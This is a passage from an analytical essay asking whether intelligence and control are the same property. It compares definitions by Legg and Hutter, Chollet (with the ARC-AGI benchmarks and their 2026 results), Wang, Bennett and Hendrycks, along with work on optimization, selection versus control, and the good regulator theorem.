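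Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out the choice of goals. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that pursues it, but they allow one thing to be both. A delivery company is an entity that sets delivery times, and its drivers and trucks are part of its system. Each driver is also an entity, with a schedule to keep and a truck as his system. The company stays in control only if the drivers' goals fit its own well enough. This alignment is one of the paper's four requirements, along with the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and requisite variety in Ashby's sense.

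Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out both alignment between parts and the setting of goals. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, pursues whatever its environment rewards and does not choose what that is. It is hard to decide whether AIXI could be in control in Chin and colleagues' sense. They would treat an AI as an entity if its behaviour were sufficiently goal-directed, and AIXI is as goal-directed as an agent can be. But whoever designed the reward seems to have a better claim to have set the goal.

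An advocate of identity can try to remove both differences. They can broaden control to mean how reliably an agent would reach its goals across many environments, not only its own. They can also drop the requirement that the agent choose those goals, which returns to the engineer's sense of control. The result is nearly Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, in which the agent is a controller and the environment is the system it regulates. Intelligence is then the ability to control many things in many situations, for whatever goal applies. The dictator and the prisoner are no longer counterexamples, because an agent's actual position doesn't count. But that position is most of what people mean by control. Someone who asks whether the public will stay in control of its government or its food supply is asking about the public's actual position, not its average performance across all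 computable environments.

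## Intelligence as learning, adaptation or a range of abilities

Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky and the cyberneticists all judge an agent by the outcomes it brings about. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He treats skill as a product of intelligence and a poor measure of it, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by building in the answers or supplying enough training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, beat the world champions in 2019 after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself, while a person can become good at the game in a tiny fraction of that time.

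### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines efficiency relative to three quantities, all measured with Kolmogorov complexity. Let $H(S)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program $S$ that performs a task at some chosen level of skill. Let $H(S \mid x)$ be the length that is still needed when $x$ is available for free. If $L_0$ is the learner before any training, its **priors** are the share of the solution it starts with:

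$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)} .$$

**Experience**, $E$, is the relevant information that the learner receives during training. At each step, it is the number of bits by which the new data reduces the information the learner still lacks. Chollet adds up the bits from every step and divides the total by $H(S)$. If a learner forgets what it has seen and receives the same information again, the formula counts that information each time.

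**Generalization difficulty** measures how far the task goes beyond the training. If $T$ is the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly, then

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid T, L_0)}{H(S)} .$$

It is close to zero when a program that fits the examples also solves the task, and high when the task requires something that neither the examples nor the learner's starting knowledge makes obvious.

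The score for one task and one course of training is proportional to $GD/(P+E)$. The full formula also multiplies by the level of skill and by a weight for how much the task matters, then averages over possible courses of training and over tasks.

Suppose two programs learn a card game whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits and end up playing equally well. One absorbs each example the first time, so it needs 800 bits of experience. The other forgets most of what it sees and needs 3,000. A third program reaches the same skill, but its designer built in 900 of the bits, so it has only 100 left to learn.

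| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Legg and Hutter's measure would partly match this ranking. It counts the reward an agent earns while it is still learning, so the quick learner scores higher than the slow one because it earns reward sooner. But the pre-programmed player would probably score highest, since it plays well from the start. The two definitions therefore differ mainly in how they treat knowledge that a system did not have to learn.

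Legg and Hutter can reply that nobody could pre-program solutions to every computable environment, so an agent with a high score across all of them must be able to learn. This is true but incomplete, because their formula gives the most weight to simple environments, which are also the easiest to prepare for. Genewein and colleagues come closer to Chollet's view by comparing AIXI with training algorithms rather than with trained models.

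Another reply is that people want results from an intelligent system. A patient choosing a surgeon cares how well she operates, not how many years she took to learn. Chollet can accept this as a reason to value skill without accepting that skill is intelligence. The three card players have the same control over the game, but by Chollet's definition the most intelligent is eight times as intelligent as the least. If we accept the definition, they are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence and control are identical, at least for control of a familiar task. The formula measures something closer to the ability to gain control of unfamiliar tasks.

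The formula has some of the same weaknesses as Legg and Hutter's. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and depends on a reference machine, and someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet deals with the choice of tasks by limiting the scope to human-like intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, has a more basic doubt about whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems about right. A retired mathematician who has become slow at learning new subjects may still be very intelligent when she works on the old ones.

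### The ARC tests

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet designed a test meant to keep priors equal and experience small. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

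*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how scores on the tests have changed. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching blindly through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%. The Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25%.

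A high score is good evidence of efficient learning only if the test-taker has not practised on similar puzzles, and the Foundation believes that leading models have done so. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles of this type, solve them and check the answers, and can then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles are new to the model. As evidence, the Foundation points out that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's code for colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Chollet had warned about skill gained through heavy training, but here the training covers a type of puzzle instead of single puzzles. Large-scale training does not explain every result, however, since Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

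ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. The Foundation made 110 of the 135 games private, and designed these to be harder than the public games and to have little in common with them.

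The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical good human player needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI system needs $a$, the score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

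The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first encounter. This doesn't show that an ordinary person could complete them all. The best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
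| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores and adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements, in a shorthand it had developed, and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This looks a lot like learning a new game.

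The gap between the two set-ups is harder to interpret. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to the model.

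The format in which a model receives the game can matter as much. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. With the grid as a table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture it needed 12 to 24, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write code it needed 6, fewer than the human figure of about 10. Banwait concludes that the bottleneck is perception rather than planning, though he ran each version only once. The Foundation had earlier reached the opposite conclusion from its own trials. With software that researchers had tailored to a few games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation took the success to show that the model could perceive the games well enough but lacked a strategy.

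Both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, measure a model together with the software around it. Frieder (2026) describes an extreme case in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. His system runs a compressed open model without internet access. It learns about a game by writing files that list the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any useful scripts, while the model itself stays unchanged. Without those files, the same model would have to start each game again whenever its context filled up. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

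ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's formula. It penalizes a system for the experience it uses within the game, but not for what it learned in training or for computation, which cost about $19,000 for Astra's 99.9% score. The results show that AI systems can now master an unfamiliar game in as few moves as people can, but not how much relevant knowledge the systems already had, which $P$ and much of $E$ were meant to capture.

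The change from puzzles to games also makes control part of the test again. A player of ARC-AGI-3 observes, acts, compares the result with its goal and corrects its course. It scores well by steering efficiently towards a preferred outcome, which is close to Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization", with moves as the resource. Legg and Hutter could fairly describe the test as a small sample of environments with an unusually strict rule about wasted time.

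### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang also makes learning central, but he focuses on the conditions under which a system learns. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and processing power. Problems can arrive at any time and may need an answer before the system has considered everything relevant. The system must also remain open to new information, including information that contradicts its existing beliefs.

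To adapt, in Wang's sense, is to use past experience to do better in future, even though nothing guarantees that the future will be similar. His own reasoning system, NARS, shows what this involves. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If $w$ is the amount of evidence and $w^+$ is the part that supports the belief, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w + k},$$

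where $k$ is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a bus has been on time on three days out of four. The belief that it is punctual has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After 99 days the confidence is 0.99. It can never reach 1, so more evidence can always change the system's mind.

AIXI does not meet Wang's conditions. It has unlimited time and memory, so it can consider every computable hypothesis before each action and never runs short of time. Its theory also assumes that the true environment is among those hypotheses, so although AIXI may lack data, it never needs a new hypothesis. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, yet it is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition. A sorting program also fails to meet Wang's conditions, because it already has everything its one task requires. MC-AIXI, the practical approximation that Legg and Veness tested, has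 a better claim to intelligence than AIXI because it has to work with limited simulations.

Defenders of goal achievement can object that this sounds strange. Suppose engineers keep adding memory and speed to an intelligent machine, and its results improve every time. If they could remove every limit, Wang would have to say that the machine was no longer intelligent. Legg and Hutter would say that limited resources are an obstacle for intelligent agents, not part of what makes them intelligent.

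Wang's best response is that his definition is useful. Every real system has too little time, so the hard part of building one is deciding what to ignore. A person who smells smoke, for example, doesn't review everything she knows about combustion. AIXI never has to choose what to think about, so its theory is little help with that choice. Excluding AIXI also makes no practical difference, because nobody can build it. Wang's definition is probably the better guide for designing a mind, but Legg and Hutter's is better for ranking minds, because Wang gives no formula for comparing the intelligence of two adaptive systems.

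Wang's definition ties intelligence less closely to control, because it judges a system by how it uses its experience, whether or not it succeeds. A shopkeeper who orders extra umbrellas after three wet winters has adapted sensibly even if the fourth is dry. But adaptation can't be completely separate from success, because a system has to be getting better at something, and Wang's systems have tasks. He requires an agent to try to gain control over those tasks by learning, but doesn't require it to succeed. This is a much weaker requirement than Poth and colleagues' standard of survival and reproduction.

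### Software and the body that runs it

The ARC results raise the question of which system a score describes. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) argues that software has no intelligence of its own. A program affects the world only through something that interprets it, such as a processor, motors and sensors, and the same program behaves differently when the interpreter changes. Bennett calls ignoring this "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance that acts through the body.

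For example, the cleaning robot's program sends signal 0 when the floor is dirty and signal 1 when it is clean. In the original robot, 0 switches on the brushes and 1 drives the robot to the other room, and the robot earns 6 points in four steps. If someone swaps the two wires, the robot leaves every dirty room without cleaning it and earns nothing, although its program is the same. The question of how intelligent the program is therefore has no definite answer unless it specifies how the program is wired to a robot.

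Bennett applies this to AIXI, which Leike and Hutter had shown can do very badly with the wrong reference machine. He thinks a better choice of machine wouldn't fix the problem, because it comes from treating the mind as software that stands outside its environment. He proposes describing the whole system, including its body, as part of the environment. On this view, intelligence is the system's ability to generalize, identify causes and adapt.

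Bennett also rejects the preference for short hypotheses. In earlier work, he recommends choosing the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the examples, the one that rules out the least. Suppose a robot has crossed a room safely several times by passing to the left of a vase. "Keep left" and "don't touch the vase" both fit, but the second allows many more routes and will still work if someone puts a chair on the left. Bennett proved that if all tasks are equally likely, no other rule for choosing hypotheses does at least as well on every task and better on some. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypothesis generalized between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. But the proof depends on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments are more common. Neither assumption follows from the meaning of "intelligence".

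Legg and Hutter have a good reply to Bennett's main argument. Their measure applies to an agent's policy, so if the agent is the whole robot, swapping the wires changes the policy and the score should fall. Bennett's objection succeeds against claims about a program considered in isolation, but not against the idea of scoring complete agents. The weighting of the environments remains subjective.

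Ma and Narayanan (2026), by contrast, argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that a computer's calculations do not depend on its physical form, and that an agent operating entirely on the internet could be intelligent. It would need "grounding", a consistent connection between its symbols and something outside them. They imagine an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It does this by selling code fixes and small software tools, and a human only carries out its instructions. Their disagreement with Bennett is smaller than it looks, because swapping the robot's wires leaves its calculation unchanged but breaks the connection between its signals and their effects, so the robot loses its grounding.

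If an agent's body counts toward its intelligence, then so does part of its situation. A robot with an extra arm can learn things that its one-armed twin cannot, and a man who loses his hands might lose some intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that conclusion when he distinguished efficiency from optimization power. Bennett's view therefore moves intelligence closer to power, even though he doesn't define it in terms of achieved goals. Chen tries to keep bodies out of the comparison by assuming that the AI systems he discusses have senses and means of action comparable to a person's. This works for ranking similar systems, but it leaves open how to compare systems whose bodies differ.

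### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists have usually measured intelligence as a set of abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) take that approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which draws on a century of test results to sort human mental abilities into broad groups. They choose ten domains and give each a weight of 10%.

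| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

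The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers disguise such gaps by letting models work with very long texts or look things up. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the ARC results suggest that a current model would do much better at on-the-spot reasoning. In those same results, however, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points when software preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows how much performance still depends on external memory.

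Equal weights favour breadth, but choosing the ten domains still involves a judgement about what matters. Legg and Hutter would say that the list measures the means humans use rather than the end they serve. People need working memory because of how their brains handle problems, and a machine might solve the same problems differently. The list also gives no credit for abilities that humans lack. These are strong objections to the profile as a general definition of intelligence. They matter less for its stated purpose of determining when AI has reached a human level, which requires a comparison with humans.

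Of these definitions, the profile is the furthest from control in the everyday sense. Someone could get full marks in all ten domains while in a prison cell. Each test does have a small goal, and Ashby would count choosing the right answer as selection. But the examiner chooses the goals and removes most of the disturbances, so a high total is weak evidence that the person can carry out a plan over several months while other people interfere.

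Ma and Narayanan also define intelligence by a list, but theirs contains motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Motivation sets goals and measures progress towards them, so their list includes the pursuit of goals. They don't require the agent to invent its goals. They say an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent as long as it achieves its goals effectively.

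### Prediction and gain

Chen reviews six ways of defining intelligence: IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximizing reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He finds prediction the most promising, because it explains a lot and researchers can test it in both people and machines. But it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. An astronomer might correctly forecast every eclipse for a thousand years, but she could not decide what to do from those forecasts alone.

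Chen therefore proposes the "extended predictive hypothesis", which says that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls "gainability". If two farmers both expect a frost but only one covers her seedlings, the other can predict but lacks gainability.

Yudkowsky and Soares's division of intelligence into prediction and steering is very similar, and defenders of goal achievement can say that Chen has described how agents achieve goals. AIXI, too, combines a method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. Chen seems to accept some of this, since he presents his hypothesis as explaining how the abilities in rival definitions are implemented. The hypothesis can still add something, because it lets researchers measure the two parts separately. If the neighbour loses his crop, a score based only on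 results would not show whether he failed to foresee the frost or failed to act.

Gain can also bring control back into the definition, depending on what gainability means. Suppose two investors correctly predict that a share will rise by 5%, and each invests everything they have. One has $1,000 and makes $50, while the other has $1 million and makes $50,000. If gainability means the amount gained, the richer investor is a thousand times better at it, and Patel's conversation partner could bring up Stalin again. If it means the proportion of the available gain that an agent captures, both investors did equally well. The second reading keeps wealth out of intelligence, but it requires a judgment about what each agent could have gained in its position. It also requires a standard for what counts as a gain. Money is easy to count, but whether an outcome is a gain may depend on what the agent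 wants. The farmer's neighbour may have wanted an excuse to give up farming, in which case leaving the seedlings uncovered was an effective use of an accurate prediction.

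## Whether control requires intelligence

If intelligence and control are the same property, whatever controls better must be more intelligent. A thermostat keeps a house within about a degree of 68°F all night, which a person switching the furnace by hand couldn't do for long. Yet even people who call the thermostat slightly intelligent don't think it is more intelligent than the person. Someone who equates intelligence with control can answer that the person controls many other things and so has more control overall. That seems fair, but the comparison then depends on how many different goals each can reach. Perhaps intelligence means that breadth, which control alone doesn't require.

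### Four simple devices

Three other devices can be compared with the thermostat. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without sensing anything or moving. A heat-seeking missile senses the heat of an aircraft's engines and adjusts its fins to fly towards them. A stored table of responses, like the one in Ned Block's thought experiment, lists what a clever person would do in every possible situation.

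The main definitions score these devices very differently.

| | Legg and Hutter's score | Optimization power | Chollet's score | Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About that of a device that never acts | A few bits | 0 | Not intelligent |
| Bottle cap | That of a device that never acts | From 0 to about $10^{25}$ bits | 0 | Not intelligent |
| Missile | About that of a device that never acts | Depends on the comparison | 0 | Not intelligent |
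| Complete table | That of the agent it copies | That of the agent it copies | 0 | Not intelligent |

Legg and Hutter's measure gives even a rock a positive score, because some environments reward doing nothing. A thermostat probably scores no higher than one wired backwards, which would heat a hot room, because for each environment that rewards heating when the reading is low, there is another of similar complexity that rewards the opposite. On Legg and Veness's practical version of the test, the thermostat's expected score is exactly zero, because it doesn't register rewards, so it behaves the same whether or not their signs are reversed.

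Measured by optimization power, the thermostat scores a few bits. If the room would otherwise be equally likely to be at any of 32 whole-degree temperatures, keeping it within a degree of the setting scores $\log_2(32/3)$, or 3.4 bits. The bottle cap can score far more. If each water molecule would otherwise be as likely to be outside the bottle as inside, the cap scores one bit per molecule, or about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ bits for half a litre. If the bottle is upright and the water would have stayed in anyway, the cap scores zero.

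None of the four devices is intelligent by Chollet's or Wang's definition. Each device starts with everything it needs for its task, so Chollet's generalization difficulty is zero. Wang requires a system to adapt under a shortage of knowledge. None of the devices does this, and the complete table has no such shortage.

Saying that a thermostat has a tiny amount of intelligence can be principled, just as a grain of sand has a tiny mass, but only if the amount comes from the same scale we use for people and that scale ranks the thermostat sensibly against other simple things. Legg and Hutter's scale puts it next to a rock, and optimization power can put it far below a bottle cap. The forum essay on the adaptive control of energy ranks the thermostat above the bottle cap, but only because its definition of intelligence includes feedback, so the ranking isn't independent evidence that control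 requires intelligence.

### Selection and control

The bottle cap's score varies so much because someone has to decide what would have happened without it. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that this problem affects controllers in general, and that the word "optimization" covers two different things. In selection, a process tries many options, finds out how good each one is and keeps the best. A program looking for a short delivery route may test a thousand routes, and only its final choice matters. In control, a system acts once, along a single path, and every step counts. A missile can't fly ten routes and keep the one that hit. (Ashby, by contrast, used "selection" for both.)

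Measuring the optimization power of a selection process is fairly objective because the options can be counted. If the delivery program picks the best of 1,024 routes, its choice represents 10 bits of optimization power. A controller takes only one path, so an observer has to imagine the others.

The number of bits credited to a missile's guidance system depends on the alternative an observer compares it with and on what the target does. Suppose a missile hits an aircraft that tried to dodge it. If the same missile with its fins locked would have hit once in 64 launches, the guidance system contributed 6 bits. If the alternative is fins that move at random, and such a missile hits once in 4,096 launches, it contributed 12 bits. If the alternative is no launch, the aircraft would never have been hit and the score is infinite. If the pilot had flown straight on, so that a missile with locked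 fins would certainly have hit, the guidance system would score zero compared with locked fins, although it worked just as well. The observer may also have to guess the goal, because a controller need not represent its goal internally.

On one definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal goes better than it would with the system absent or randomly scrambled. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, rejects this kind of definition because it would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adds that it also excludes some real optimizers. He draws on philosophical cases in which a person acts freely although something else would have produced the same result anyway. Similarly, if a backup thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails, removing the main one doesn't affect the temperature, even though the main one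 was clearly controlling it.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves in a real game, but it also performs selection when it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations. We judge its selection by how well the chosen move rates in its own model of the game, and its control by whether it wins. A program with a faulty model of the rules could therefore be excellent at selection and still lose every game.

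"Risks from Learned Optimization", the influential paper Demski was answering, counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs. This definition excludes bottle caps, but Demski points out that it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. It may exclude guided missiles too, if they track a target with a simple model and steer by a formula. He thinks systems start to look like agents at some point before they search internally, but he isn't sure where.

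Many good controllers don't need to search for a rule because someone has already found one. Once an engineer knows that a furnace warms a house, "heat when cold" is the obvious rule to build into the thermostat. Someone who thinks intelligence and control are the same thing could say that the thermostat's control depends on the engineer's intelligence. But that is a weaker claim, about where controllers come from, and it fails for plants, which evolved, unless natural selection is intelligent.

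### Recovering from disturbances

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization without requiring a designer or an internal search. He considers where a whole physical system tends to go, including both whatever is steering and whatever it steers. An optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction. It must also keep moving towards the same targets if something disturbs it on the way.

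His opening example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving it in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program corrects it and still reaches 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. It doesn't always recover, however, since overwriting the guess with −1 sends it to −1.414, the other square root. A team of builders behaves similarly on a larger scale, putting a wall back up if someone removes it overnight.

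Billiard balls fail the test because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because a push puts it into a new orbit, and it doesn't return to the old one. A bottle cap fails because the target states and the basin are the same. Water that starts in the bottle stays there, but a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back. A house with a thermostat passes because it returns to 68°F from any temperature the furnace can correct.

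A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley recovers from a push but not from a fence across its path. If a robot lifts the ball over fences, the system can recover from many more disturbances. Flint treats the difference as a matter of degree. This gives a sensible meaning to "a tiny amount" of control and is a clear improvement on the scores for the bottle cap.

He also asks how easily a small change would give a system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can give the robot a new destination for the ball, but moving the bottom of the valley would take a larger change. The thermostat is easy to retarget with its dial, but only within a single range of goals.

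More robust systems aren't always more intelligent, though. A tree can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, while a single wrong bit can disable a robot. A ball rolling into a hollow needs no information at all. Suppose a groundskeeper digs the hollow to collect stray balls, and it brings them there reliably despite disturbances. An advocate might object that gravity isn't controlling the ball because nobody chose where it should go, but here the groundskeeper chose the destination. The hollow meets the engineer's definition of control, and I see no reason to call it intelligent.

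### The good regulator theorem

Even if the hollow and the thermostat can do their simple tasks without intelligence, good control of anything complicated might still require an internal model of it. A model that predicts the effects of actions is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so much of the claim that control requires intelligence would survive. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that good control requires such a model in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*.

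In their set-up, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. Each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator is best if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or hot, and a building can either heat or cool its rooms.

| | Heat | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Cold weather | Comfortable | Freezing |
| Hot weather | Stifling | Comfortable |

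Heating in cold weather and cooling in hot weather always make the rooms comfortable, so the entropy is zero. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always follows a fixed rule of this kind, with one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. If these outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their entropy is 0.97 bits. By choosing the action that leads to the likelier outcome more often, the regulator could change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and lower the entropy to 0.88 bits, so it wasn't one of the best. In a best regulator, all the actions used in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome.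 Dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcome and leaves a fixed rule.

Conant and Ashby concluded that good regulation requires making a model, and that a brain must therefore model its environment. They were thinking mainly of regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it does any damage. For example, a cow's skin senses cold air, and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. A thermostat responds only after the temperature has moved away from its setting, which they considered a primitive and inferior method.

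John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the word "model" means very little in the theorem. The proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer anything. A device that copied the state as its output would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a device that always does the same thing would count too. If closed shutters kept the building comfortable in any weather, a regulator that always left them closed would be perfect and, by this definition, a model of the weather. The word "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is also too strong, because they admit that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models.

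### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. In his version, the regulator first receives some evidence about the system and stores a summary of that evidence. It then receives information about which of many possible tasks it faces, and has to act using only the summary and this later information.

For example, a courier looks at the morning traffic reports, writes a note and throws the reports away. Later she learns where she has to go. If she only ever goes to the bank, she can write "take the bridge", with nothing about traffic. If she could be going anywhere, she needs to record how likely each road is to be jammed. Suppose the bridge is the best route for some errand when the chance of a jam there is 60%, but not when it is 70%. If her note doesn't distinguish the two, she will sometimes take a worse route.

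Wentworth proves that if such a task exists for every pair of different beliefs, the smallest summary that always allows the best action contains the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence, and nothing else. The regulator can encode these probabilities in any way. This is a much better sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's. The repaired theorem requires perfect decisions, a penalty for storing information and a wide variety of later tasks. A thermostat doesn't face that variety of tasks, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model.

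Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and a thermostat turns the heater on at 68°F and off at 69°F. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is at 68°F and "off" as the belief that it is at 69°F. The thermostat switches state every minute, which is how those beliefs should change as the room warms and cools.

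The result applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. They stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices about what the system is and what it is for. If every controller has a model in this sense, having one is not evidence of intelligence.

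### What an agent with many goals must contain

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without internal representations. Richens and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents can't work this way. They prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains enough information to work out how the environment behaves.

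The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it must be at least 90% of the best possible chance.

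An observer can recover the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time, a figure the observer doesn't know. The robot's goal is for the door to open either at most $r$ times in ten pushes or more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one alternative. At $r = 6$, the chance of "at most" is 35%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". At $r = 7$, the chance of "at most" is 62%, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

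If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.23 for goals of depth 10, 0.07 for depth 100 and 0.02 for depth 1,000. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the probability can be estimated from it to within 0.07, provided it achieves that rate at depth 1,000. The bound is less useful for rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 100, the estimate for an event that happens once in 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from zero to nearly six in 1,000.

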